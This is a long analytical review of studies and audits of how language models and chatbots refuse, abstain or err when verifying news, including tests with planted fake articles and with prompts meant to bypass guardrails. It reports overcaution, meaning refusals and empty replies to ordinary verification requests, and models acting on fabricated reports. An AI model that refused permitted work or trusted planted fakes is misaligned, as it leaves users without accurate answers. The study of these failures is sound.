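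Pressure from the user may have made the models cautious, but the request itself could also explain the result. "I can't confirm that" is a natural reply to someone who asks for confirmation, and the researchers counted it as abstention. They acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects. In another version, the model's own previous turn stated an answer confidently, and Gemma's abstention fell by 31.9 points. So an earlier verdict in a conversation could make a later refusal less likely, even though it adds no evidence.

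Wording that the user never sees can have a similar effect. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), a search tool sometimes returned a one-line refusal instead of results. On questions that two models could not answer from their searches, they abstained on average 79.5% of the time after a bare refusal, 83.7% after a refusal with an explanation, and 92.5% after one with a directive. The extra abstentions were appropriate because the evidence was missing, but they show that two news chatbots with the same model and the same search results could decline at different rates if their search tools' messages were worded differently.

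### The missing experiment

None of these tests answers the question for news articles. Qazi and colleagues come closest because they used four prompting strategies, some in the style of ordinary citizens and others in the style of professional fact-checkers. However, they tested claims that fact-checkers had selected, not articles that a reader had just come across.

A suitable experiment would start with equal numbers of real and fake articles. Half of each would concern sensitive subjects such as wars and elections, and the other half harmless ones such as sport, with similar dates and amounts of coverage. The model would see every article under several wordings, each time in a new conversation:

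| Wording | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| "Is this article real?" | How often the model declines an ordinary request |
| The same question, with "real", "fake" and "can't tell" as options | Whether a menu with a way out changes the rate |
| The same question, with only "real" and "fake" as options | What the model answers when it has to choose |
| The ordinary question, with "Say so if you are not sure" | Whether extra refusals replace errors or correct verdicts |
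| "Can you confirm this article?" | Whether a request for confirmation produces more refusals |

Each row would need several paraphrases, or the result could depend on how a single sentence is worded. People would have to read the replies and sort them into verdicts, safety refusals, abstentions, hedges and empty outputs, since a program that looks for "sorry" or "no" would miscount them.

The researchers would also have to count errors, separately for real and fake articles. Wording can change these too. For example, some prompts reduce false alarms on entertainment news. A prompt that made the model call every article fake would eliminate refusals but be useless for telling real articles from fake ones.

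The most informative result would be how accurately the model answered, when forced to, on articles it had declined to judge when asked the ordinary question. If it got 95 out of 100 right, most of those refusals were unnecessary. If it got 50 right, it was probably guessing, and the refusals were justified. If it got 66 right, the formula used for the logic puzzles would again imply that it could judge about a third of them without guessing. But with only 100 declined articles, the margin of error around that estimate would run from about 13% to 51%. Halving the margin would take 400 declined articles. A model that declined 6% of the time, the rate of GPT-5.2's empty replies to fake claims, would have to be tested on nearly 6,700 articles to decline that many.

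## Experiments that change the task

Even when the wording changes, the model still has to say whether something is true. A model doing a different task, such as predicting a share price, can treat the same news article very differently.

*One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) provides the clearest example. The models answered "unknown" when asked about events in 2026. They nearly always called invented reports from 2026 fabricated when asked to check them, but relied on those same reports when asked for a forecast.

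### Forecasting from a fake article

Some forecasting systems search the news before making a prediction, and Zhang and Stadie tested whether someone could steer them by publishing one fake article. They used 183 questions about share prices and 308 about sports, politics and economic data. For each question, a language model that wasn't being tested wrote a fake report supporting a chosen answer. For a question about how Disney's shares would move over five days, the model wrote that US regulators had fined the company $2.5 billion. The researchers searched the web to rule out any real report of the event, and one of them read every article.

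In the main test, a model read five news passages, with the fake at the top, and then gave a forecast. The researchers compared this with its forecast without the fake. When the original forecast was the opposite of what the fake suggested, adding the fake reversed it 82% of the time on share prices and 74% on the other questions. On share prices, the rate was about 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash, 83% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, 87% for GPT-5.6 and 97% for Grok 4.20.

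Some of these reversals mean little, because many forecasts were close to zero and could change sign by chance. Repeating the share forecasts with no fake reversed 17% of them. But among forecasts large enough for a user to act on, the fake still reversed 76%.

The researchers also put a genuine article in the same position. A decision here is a forecast of up, down or no clear move for shares, and a yes or no for the other questions.

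| Article added | Share price decisions changed | Median change in share forecast | Other decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 64% | 1.0 points | 52% |
| Genuine | 22% | 0.2 points | 17% |

Adding a new document therefore doesn't fully explain the effect. However, the comparison favours the fakes, because each one addressed the exact question and reported something important. A genuine report of a $2.5 billion fine would presumably have moved the forecast too, and should have. The table shows that models act on fake news, but not that they trust it more than equally relevant and important real news.

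The models' written explanations are better evidence that they accepted the fakes. When models searched once and forecast once, they cited the invented event as a reason for 95% of the forecasts, and only 6% of the explanations expressed doubt that it had happened. The prompt included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically.

### Asking whether the article is fake

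Zhang and Stadie then showed four of the models each passage on its own, gave them the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The results were very different:

| Model | Fake articles called fabricated | Genuine passages called fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

On average, the models flagged 98% of the fake passages (first column) but also 46% of the genuine ones, so the researchers say the first column doesn't show nearly perfect detection. If one passage in five is fake, only about 35% of the flagged passages will be fake. If one in a hundred is fake, which is probably closer to what an ordinary reader sees, the figure drops to about 2%. Zhang and Stadie explain that a model can't check events from after its knowledge cutoff, so it can't distinguish real news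 about them from invented news.

That explanation is slightly overstated. When told that exactly one of five passages was fake, the models picked the right one 94% of the time. So they could tell which passage was the most suspicious, but not how suspicious a passage has to be before it is probably fake.

The models also seem to have responded to an article's general character rather than to its facts. When the researchers changed one fact in each of a set of genuine articles, the models flagged 35% of the altered articles, compared with 34% of the unaltered genuine passages in that test. A forger who edits a real story would therefore be much harder to catch than one who invents a whole event.

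The wording of the question may also have raised the number of passages flagged. The researchers asked only whether a passage was fabricated, so a model that tends to answer yes would flag genuine passages too. Asking whether the same passages were genuine would show how much of the 46% comes from this tendency.

Neither task can show how often these models would refuse to verify news. The fabrication question allowed only true or false as answers, and in the forecasting task the researchers instructed the models never to refuse to give a number. The models could admit ignorance when the format allowed it. Before the share price tests, the researchers asked them about each of 20 dated events from 2026 without supplying any news, and every model answered "unknown" every time.

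### When doubt doesn't change the answer

A model can also express doubt about a story and carry on with the task. Zhang and Stadie built a version of the AIA Forecaster, a system in which ten agents search the news and forecast separately and a supervisor reviews their forecasts. In 29% of the runs with a fake article, the supervisor noted that only one report described the event or that other coverage didn't mention it. But the system used the supervisor's forecast only when the supervisor's confidence was high, which happened in 10 of 300 runs. In the rest, it reported the average of the agents' forecasts, regardless of what the supervisor had written.

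In another test, the researchers added two fakes that pointed in opposite directions. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about which way the price would go. The share of forecasts that were too small to act on also fell, from 68% without any fakes to 31% when the model had read both. In one pair, one fake said that the chipmaker Texas Instruments had won a huge supply contract, and the other said that the US government was suing it. GLM-5.3 Flash predicted a 4% rise when the contract came first and a 6.5% fall when the lawsuit came first.

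*Corporate Loyalty* (2026) also found that models given news stories often doubted the stories were real but seldom refused. Anthropic's models showed this doubt in 22% of samples about Anthropic and 9% of samples about other companies. The subject of a story may therefore affect how suspicious a model is, even when the model goes on to answer. The difference does not necessarily reflect loyalty, since a model may know more about its own maker or be quicker to suspect a test when a prompt mentions that company.

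### Producing a fact and checking one

A user can ask a model for a fact ("What was the score?") or ask it to check one ("Was the score 98 to 91?"). Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared the two using closing values of the S&P 500 share index, NBA basketball scores and winning lottery numbers. The facts dated from 2002 to 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs. For each fact, the researchers asked the models to produce the answer, to judge the correct answer, and to judge a slightly altered one.

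The percentages below are averages over the three kinds of fact:

| Model | Produced the right answer | Accepted a correct statement | Rejected an incorrect statement | Ever refused to produce | Ever refused to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% | Yes | No |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% | Yes | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% | Yes | No |
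| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% | No | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% | No | No |

The refusals to produce an answer mostly made sense. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused most often on lottery numbers, which were the hardest, less often on basketball, and least often on share prices, which were the easiest. The GPT-5.4 models were also especially likely to refuse lottery questions. But when the same models had to check an answer, they never refused, however little they knew. GPT-5.4 nano gave a verdict every time, even though it couldn't produce a single correct answer and its verdicts were no better than guesses.

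Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning about a lottery draw in August 2002 shows how this can happen. The model wrote that it had no direct access to a database of past draws, reasoned that statements in prompts like this one are often accurate, and accepted the numbers. In another reply, it suspected the numbers were a made-up test. In both cases it was guessing about the prompt because it couldn't recall the draw.

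These results rule out the claim that language models in general refuse to verify. Judging by the sample sizes, each of the six models did about 8,700 checks, and none refused once. A false-refusal problem with news must therefore depend on something more specific, such as the topic, the age of the event, the form of the material or the answers the model is allowed to give.

The facts in the experiment were old, harmless and short, and the models had to answer true or false. News verification differs in all of these ways, so the experiment can't show which difference matters. The answer format could explain much of the absence of refusals, since GPT-5.1 often chose "uncertain" when that was an option in HALLMARK, the test on research citations.

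A model may also be able to check a fact that it refuses to produce. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Davidson and colleagues found a likely reason by training eight small open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it, and when they were later trained on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce it sooner than the ability to recognise it.

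However, when the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training, the models produced the new answer but confirmed both versions when asked to check them. News often reports changes of this kind, so after further training a model might correctly name the new transport minister and still agree that the old one is in office.

### Writing a fact-check, answering a question and reading documents

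An older study allows a comparison between changing the task and supplying evidence. In *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence*, Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024) gave four models 100 true claims and 84 false health claims that cite a real study as support. One of the false claims says that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, based on a study of a related drug, chloroquine, in cell cultures. The models had to write a fact-checking article from memory, say from memory whether the claim was true, or judge it after reading relevant passages. For the false claims, the passages came from the misused study.

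The researchers didn't report refusals separately, but they note that the percentages may not add up to 100% when a model refuses. The shortfall therefore gives a rough refusal rate, shown here for two of the models:

| Model and task | No answer, false claims | No answer, true claims | False claims called true | True claims called false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fact-checking article | 11% | 22% | 0% | 43% |
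| Llama 3 8B, plain question | 0% | 2% | 8% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B, with passages | 0% | 0% | 44% | 16% |
| GPT-4, fact-checking article | 0% | 1% | 0% | 23% |
| GPT-4, plain question | 0% | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| GPT-4, with passages | 0% | 0% | 27% | 4% |

Llama 3 almost stopped refusing when the researchers asked it a plain question without giving it any evidence, so the change of task must explain nearly all of the drop in refusals. GPT-4's missing answers on true claims disappeared only when it had passages to read. That fits a lack of evidence better, but there were only about seven such claims (7%).

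The models also made different types of errors. When writing fact-checking articles, they almost never endorsed a false claim but wrongly rejected many true ones. Glockner and colleagues had expected some such bias, because most published fact-checks are about misinformation. When given passages to read, the models rejected fewer true claims but accepted far more false ones. As in the forecasting test, they tended to go along with the documents they were given, although here the documents were genuine and the claims misused them.

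Counting only refusals would also miss some of GPT-4's caution. It stopped refusing, but its "not enough information" answers on false claims rose from 15% in the fact-checking articles to 28% with the plain question and 38.5% with passages.

### Taking the evidence away

Newer tests ask models to judge the same claims with and without the evidence that settles them. Pavlíček and colleagues did this with their 300 claims. In both conditions, the passages given for each claim included some that fact-checkers had written about other claims on related topics. Only one condition also included the evidence for the claim itself.

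| | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Definite verdicts with the evidence | 203 | 146 |
| Definite verdicts without it | 43 | 21 |
| Correct verdicts without it | 27 | 17 |

Removing the evidence cut the smaller model's coverage from 68% to 14% and the larger one's from 49% to 7%. The claims and instructions stayed the same, so the evidence, not the topics, accounted for most of the difference.

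The larger model's reluctance helped when the evidence was missing but led it to miss correct verdicts when the evidence was there. For example, one claim names two men and says that a court sentenced them to eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence describes the attack and the sentences but doesn't name the men. The smaller model called the missing names a minor gap and accepted the claim. The larger one answered "not enough information" because nothing linked those names to the attack. The prompt had asked for evidence of the whole claim, and the larger model applied that requirement more literally than the people who labelled the claim "supported".

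Text that is closely related to a claim can have the opposite effect, even if it doesn't settle the matter. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* includes 65 claims about Wikipedia topics for which the correct label is "not enough information". A 9-billion-parameter model labelled 49 of them correctly when it could search only a small, selected collection, which often contained nothing on the subject. When it could search all of Wikipedia, it labelled only 14 correctly. Nearly all the new errors were definite verdicts, so finding pages about the right subject seems to have made the model much readier to decide. A few of these verdicts may have been reasonable, because the researchers didn't check whether Wikipedia contained evidence that justified them.

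### Abstentions that come from the software

Fact-checking systems often pass the model's verdict through automatic rules before showing it to anyone. For example, the system studied in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* required a definite verdict to have at least one passage that the model itself had marked as supporting that verdict. If a verdict broke a rule, the software replaced it with "not enough information".

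The researchers looked at 33 claims that ended with this label although the model had all the evidence it needed, and concluded that both the model and the rules were responsible for the abstentions. The model withheld the verdict on only 15 of the claims. On the other 18, it gave a different answer and the rules overturned it.

| Source | Reason for "not enough information" | Claims |
|---|---|---|
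| Rules | A further check of who said what, and when, blocked the verdict | 8 |
| Rules | The verdict contradicted the model's own reasoning | 5 |
| Rules | The model had marked no single passage as backing the verdict | 3 |
| Rules | The model reported conflicting evidence but hadn't marked reliable passages on both sides | 2 |
| Model | It would not infer that one stated fact ruled out another | 5 |
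| Model | It would not reject a claim just because it came from a satirical or fake site | 4 |
| Model | It did not do a calculation or make a judgement that the verdict required | 4 |
| Model | It was unsure what an unusual phrase meant | 2 |

The split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved replies. The reasons are less certain because Claude, another AI model, proposed the finer categories after reading the cases.

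The attribution check, which tests who said what, caused the most trouble. The software ran it whenever a claim contained a word such as "said", "declared" or "announced", and also ran it on "35% of revenue goes to states" because it mistook "states" for a verb. In seven of the eight cases in the table, the verdict that the check blocked was correct. On 100 claims from real fact-checks, the rules together reduced the number of correct answers from 71 to 65. On the Wikipedia claims, they did no overall harm.

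In five cases, the model's verdict contradicted its reasoning. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence saying that the holiday honours them and reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. The rules detected the contradiction and changed the label to "not enough information". In all five cases, the software could have recovered the correct verdict from the model's assessments of the passages.

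The model's own abstentions also had little to do with danger or sensitivity. For instance, it would not conclude from a passage calling *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* science fiction that the film isn't horror. It required an explicit statement in cases where the people who labelled the claims had accepted an inference.

Pavlíček and colleagues found rules blocking verdicts in a different system, in which two models quote evidence for or against a claim, a third judges the quotations, and software works out the verdict. One claim was that tourism makes up 24% of Kenya's economy. The evidence put the figure at 8.2%, 10% and 10.9%. Three models working alone all rejected the claim, but all six versions of the larger system withheld a verdict. In the version the researchers describe in detail, all the models classified the figures as contradicting the claim, but a rule blocked the verdict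 because the claim didn't state the period it covered.

Rules won't usually be the main cause. Across the ten models compared in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, 476 answers were "not enough information" on claims that had a definite correct label. The rules produced 85 of these and the models 391. The researchers didn't check whether every set of passages was complete, so some of the 391 may have been justified.

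## What deployed chatbots do with news questions

People who check the news with AI usually use a product rather than a bare model with a researcher's prompt. The company behind the product adds web search, hidden instructions, filters and settings, any of which can cause or prevent a refusal.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, the United States attacked Caracas and captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, the magazine WIRED asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an answer engine built around web search, also denied the invasion and suggested that any "sensational claims" probably came from misinformation. Claude first said that it had no information about such an event, then searched the web. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus notes that Claude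 and Google's chatbot did not get the question wrong.

ChatGPT gave a definite but wrong verdict by denying that the capture had happened. The version WIRED used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, and it treated an event missing from its training data as one that had not happened. Claude abstained in its first sentence, which was reasonable for a model that had not yet searched. If someone had pasted in a newspaper's report of the capture and asked whether it was real, ChatGPT would presumably have called a genuine article fake, and a count of refusals would have missed the error.

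WIRED called these errors "expected behavior" for models with old training data. Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism rejected that explanation in the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). The Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on January 5, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so old training data alone can't explain the first answer.

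According to CJR, most chatbots don't search for every question because live search is expensive and slow. Automated software decides when to search, using signals from the prompt and its context, and the companies don't disclose how it works. It can wrongly treat the training data as sufficient. But Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after hearing of the error, found it already corrected, and suspected that OpenAI had patched that particular error. Under either explanation, the fault lay in the software around the model. Distinguishing between the two would have required asking the question many times within the same hour and recording when ChatGPT searched.

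Perplexity gave a different reason. Its spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so spent less computing power on the answer. A safeguard did react to a harmless news question, much as the alignment explanation would predict, but the user got a false denial instead of a refusal. Caution built into a product can therefore cause false answers as well as refusals. CJR warns that such replies could persuade people who have read accurate news that someone has manipulated them.

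### When chatbots said "I'm unable to"

Two years earlier, the usual problem was that chatbots gave no answer. For the Reuters Institute's *‘I’m unable to’*, researchers asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard (now Gemini) in January and February 2024 for the top five headlines on particular news sites. They tested 15 outlets in each of ten countries in three waves, which produced 900 replies. Both chatbots could search the web, though ChatGPT only in its paid Enterprise version. ChatGPT gave no headlines 54% of the time and Bard 95%. In these cases, they almost always said something like "I'm unable to directly access this website".

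Checking whether a newspaper published an article is a different task from fetching its headlines, but a chatbot needs access to the newspaper's site for both. Many publishers had blocked ChatGPT with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated visitors should stay away from. ChatGPT gave no headlines for 54% of requests overall, but the rate was 86% for sites that blocked it and 20% for the others. Blocking therefore probably explains much of ChatGPT's apparent reluctance.

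Blocking doesn't explain everything. In five of the ten countries, Bard never returned a headline, which looks more like a company's decision than repeated failures to open pages. ChatGPT's rate also rose by about 15 points between the first and second waves, with identical prompts and no announced change. When ChatGPT did answer, it was often wrong about what it had found. Only 8% to 10% of requests produced a current top story, and about 3% produced a headline from a different outlet, the kind of mistake that matters when verifying authenticity.

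Refusals and evasions were also common on political topics at the time. According to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, two European research groups, AI Forensics and AlgorithmWatch, investigated Microsoft's Copilot in late 2023 and found "evasive answers" as well as errors about elections in Switzerland and two German states. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Leading AI chatbots spread Russian disinformation narratives, new research shows* reports an early audit of Russian disinformation by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Ten chatbots refused 144 of 570 prompts (25%), debunked the false story in 245 replies and repeated it in 181, including 29 with a disclaimer.

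### Fewer refusals, more false answers

By August 2025, the chatbots in NewsGuard's regular audit had stopped refusing to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) covers ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. NewsGuard gave each chatbot ten false claims in three forms: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious prompt meant to bypass its guardrails (Euronews, 2025). Each chatbot therefore gave 30 replies.

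The table also includes the previous month's results, from NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The "debunked" figures for the two Augusts are what remains after subtracting the other columns.

| Audit | Repeated the false claim | No response | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

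Over the year, coverage rose from 69% to 100%, while selective accuracy fell from 74% to 65%. For every 100 prompts, users got 31 fewer refusals, 14 more correct replies and 17 more false ones. The cautious chatbots of 2024 were better only if a refusal does less than about 55% as much harm as a false answer. NewsGuard (2025) acknowledges in its press release that the failure rate fell from 49% to 35% if refusals count as failures. The headline that false information doubled is accurate, but chatbots also debunked more false claims than before.

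NewsGuard attributes the change to web search. It says chatbots that used to cite their data cutoffs or decline sensitive topics now search a web full of propaganda and repeat what they find. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, it argues that refusing had "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

The timing fits only part of this explanation. Nearly all the refusals had gone by July 2025, when the share of false answers was only two points higher than a year earlier. That share then rose by 15 points in August, while refusals fell by only five. The July audit included an eleventh chatbot, but leaving it out could have raised July's share of false answers to 22% at most. A better explanation is that August's claims may have been harder, since each month's audit uses new ones. NewsGuard (2025) reported that the failure rate, which includes refusals, fell from 40% in June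 to 25% in July.

The results for individual chatbots, which The Decoder lists, also make it hard to blame the false answers on the loss of refusals. Perplexity refused nothing in August 2024 and debunked every claim, yet a year later it repeated false claims in 14 of 30 replies. Claude did so in only 3 of 30 and Gemini in 5 of 30, although neither refused anything. The gap between Claude and Gemini is too small to mean much with so few replies. Perplexity's decline is consistent with NewsGuard's point about polluted sources, and it does not suggest that restoring refusals would have been the best remedy.

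A product can also answer every question and get most of them wrong. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) describes an earlier test of AI search tools in which only ChatGPT Search answered all 200 queries. It was completely right on 28% of them and completely wrong on 57%.

NewsGuard's "no response" figure combines abstentions, where chatbots cited their data cutoffs, with safety refusals, where they avoided sensitive topics. A third of the prompts were malicious, and developers would want a chatbot to decline to write propaganda, but NewsGuard's broader failure rate counts all of these non-responses as failures. Without separate counts for the three kinds of prompt, it is impossible to say how much of the 31% no-response rate in August 2024 came from honest questions about the news.

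### How auditors choose their questions

Ten claims are a small sample, so replacing one could change the overall score by several points. In August 2025, for example, NewsGuard asked the ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had likened Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six repeated the story, a Russian fabrication, as fact.

The company also deliberately picks difficult cases. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the leading and malicious prompts as "a feature, not a bug", because some people use chatbots to confirm what they already believe or to produce propaganda. That is a good reason to include such prompts, but including them means the 35% doesn't measure how often ordinary news questions get a false answer. Ordinary use has problems too. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists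 judged more than 3,000 replies from AI assistants and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them.

NewsGuard tests chatbots only on false claims, which is a more serious limitation for the question of verification. A chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. The results could not have included ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, because the capture really happened. An audit of verification would also need true reports, preferably some so surprising that they sound invented.

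The products also keep changing. NewsGuard warns that repeating its audit weeks later will probably produce different replies, because new fact-checks appear and companies adjust their models and guardrails. Replies can also vary with the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time. That rate is lower than in August 2025, but the January audit used ten new claims and an extra chatbot, so the drop doesn't establish that the products had improved.

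NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the results. It offers its data to AI companies for training models and building guardrails, and NewsGuard (2026) announced a browser extension that displays its ratings beside the sources cited by ChatGPT and Gemini. It has also launched a news chatbot that draws only on sources it rates as reliable and competes with the chatbots it audits. These products give the company a reason to emphasise the rise in false answers over the rise in correct ones. They also give it a reason to blame unreliable sources, which the products are designed to filter out, though none of this shows that its counts are wrong.

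### Tests from August and September 2026

*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a newer test, which NewsGuard also helped the American broadcaster NPR with. NewsGuard's researchers wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot identified the false premise.

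The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time and failed to challenge them in 12 of 180 replies, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 pages of results, or 15%, even though NPR counted a page as a failure only if its relevant links offered nothing but false information. AI summaries at the top of the search results failed more often than the ordinary links, though Google's summaries mostly got the stories right. Google objected that the questions were "rare" rather than representative, and that many of the replies counted as failures contained useful context and links.

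If the chatbots debunked about 135 of the 180 stories and failed on 12, roughly 33 replies did neither. That is about 18%, close to the 16% of unclear replies in the earlier audit of fabrications from influence operations. Some of these replies may have been refusals or hedges, but the published account includes no count. The questions were also a poor test of refusals to verify, because a user who asks why Ukraine bombed a monastery has already assumed that it did, and the chatbot has to correct that assumption without being asked to check it.

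One error in the test did concern authenticity. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI later said it could not confirm the claim's numbers. That was a better answer about veracity, but a reader would also have needed to know that *Le Point* was not the source.

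Full Fact's analysis, published the same month, suggests that the problem extends beyond foreign propaganda. Its journalists asked chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online, and the chatbots gave them misinformation about AI-generated images and royal fallouts as well as wars.

Another NewsGuard audit, from September 2026, tested seven chatbots on elections and examined the sources behind their 168 replies. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the replies cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local news outlet, and only one reply identified such a site as partisan. This is a problem for anyone who uses search to verify an article, because a chatbot may treat a second site from the same political network as independent confirmation. NewsGuard's commercial interest applies here too, because its labels are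 meant to tell readers who is behind a news site.

### The same model through different routes

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) compares the same model in different products, which none of these audits does. The project began after one X user shared a link to a news story about an EU plan to open the Erasmus student exchange to several North African countries, and another asked X's chatbot, "@grok, is it true?" Grok's sceptical reply mentioned "native interests", and in a later exchange Grok cited Frank Salter, who argues that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject this theory.

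The researchers condensed Salter's argument into a short statement that starts with accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives and ends with the claim that migration and mixing erode a population's evolutionary benefits. They asked more than 25 versions of Claude, Grok, GPT and Gemini to rate its reliability from 0 to 100 and to reply only with the number. They also used two control statements: a standard account of natural selection and the discredited idea that children inherit the muscles their parents built through exercise. The tests ran from October 2025 to February 2026 in the web apps and through the API, the programming interface for developers.

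No model refused to rate either control. Two refused to rate Salter's argument, and the table compares them with their successors:

| Model | Access | Date | Refusals | Score when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Web app | November 2025 | 15 of 15 | None given |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | API | November 2025 | 0 of 20 | 25 every time |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | API | February 2026 | None | 15 |
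| Claude Opus 4.6 | Web app | February 2026 | None | 15 |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | API | November 2025 | 6 of 20 | 17.5 on average |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | API | February 2026 | 3 of 20 | About 17 on average |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | API | February 2026 | 0 of 20 | 24.5 on average |

The topic clearly made a difference. The claim about inherited muscles is also false, and every model scored it close to zero, so the two models were not refusing just because a statement was wrong. In one refusal, GPT-5.1 Chat objected to "socially harmful" claims about the genetic integrity of groups. But the Salter statement also mixes accepted science with an unsupported conclusion, which makes it harder to rate with a single number. A third control with the same mixture on a harmless subject would have shown how much the mixture mattered.

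The access route mattered just as much for Claude. The same version that refused every time in the web app gave a score of 25 every time through the API. Training alone can't explain the difference, because both routes were supposed to lead to the same model. A filter that simply blocks replies is also unlikely, since Claude explained that a score would lend scientific credibility to a contested and ideologically loaded argument. Hidden instructions in the web app could have produced such a reply, but the researchers had no access to them. GPT-5.1 Chat refused only through the API, so web apps are not always the more cautious route.

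GPT-5.1 Chat also responded inconsistently to identical requests. It refused on some runs and gave a score on others, even though the researchers had set the API's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. At a refusal rate of 6 in 20, someone who asked once would have had a 70% chance of not seeing a refusal.

Scarso and colleagues conclude that Claude and GPT both became less likely to refuse within one release. Their evidence doesn't fully support this for Claude, because they tested its next version, Opus 4.5, only through the API, where Opus 4.1 had not refused either. The web app had stopped refusing by Opus 4.6, but they can't tell which release or setting caused the change. For GPT, the drop from 3 refusals in 20 to none in 20 could be chance, but the 9 refusals in 40 over both rounds make a real change more likely.

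They regard refusing as the most defensible response in the test, because giving any number treats the statement as ordinary science. That is fair for a prompt that demanded a number and forbade explanation. Claude's refusal told the user what was wrong with the argument, which is more informative than a score of 25 alone. Someone counting only scores would record the refusal as a missing answer, although it came close to a verdict.

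Verdicts can differ between the web app and the API as much as refusals do. In late October 2025, Grok 4's scores for the Salter statement in the web app ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version and the API average was still 24.8. Between the two tests, Elon Musk had reposted a message about an update to Grok's hidden instructions. By February 2026, a newer version, Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged 75 through the API but gave a score of 0 in 13 of 15 web app runs.

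This limits how far LiveFact's results apply to ChatGPT, because Xu and colleagues used GPT-5.2 through the API. On the Salter statement, GPT-5.2 averaged nearly the same through the API (20.0) as in the web app (20.6) and never refused. That result doesn't show whether GPT-5.2's empty replies to fake war news would also appear in the app. Testing that would require putting the same 83 claims to both the API and the app.

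## How accurate models are when they answer, and what readers do with the result

If refusals were the only obstacle to checking news with language models, a model that did give a verdict would nearly always be right. Several studies let us test this because they record which verdicts were wrong as well as how many were missing. Two others measured what people believed after a chatbot checked the news for them.

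### Political claims

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims from the archive of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. The models had to predict which of six ratings PolitiFact had given each claim, from "true" to "pants on fire", its label for claims that are both false and ridiculous. The prompt also offered "not enough information", so the models could decline to pick a rating, although the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's summary of the study mentions only the six ratings.

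The table gives each model's macro F1 score, which weights all six ratings equally. For each rating, the score combines how often the model is right when it assigns that rating and what share of the claims with that rating it identifies. A perfect model would score 1.

| Model | From memory | With web search | With curated evidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 0.38 | – | 0.91 | – |
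| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | – | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | – | 0.38 | – |

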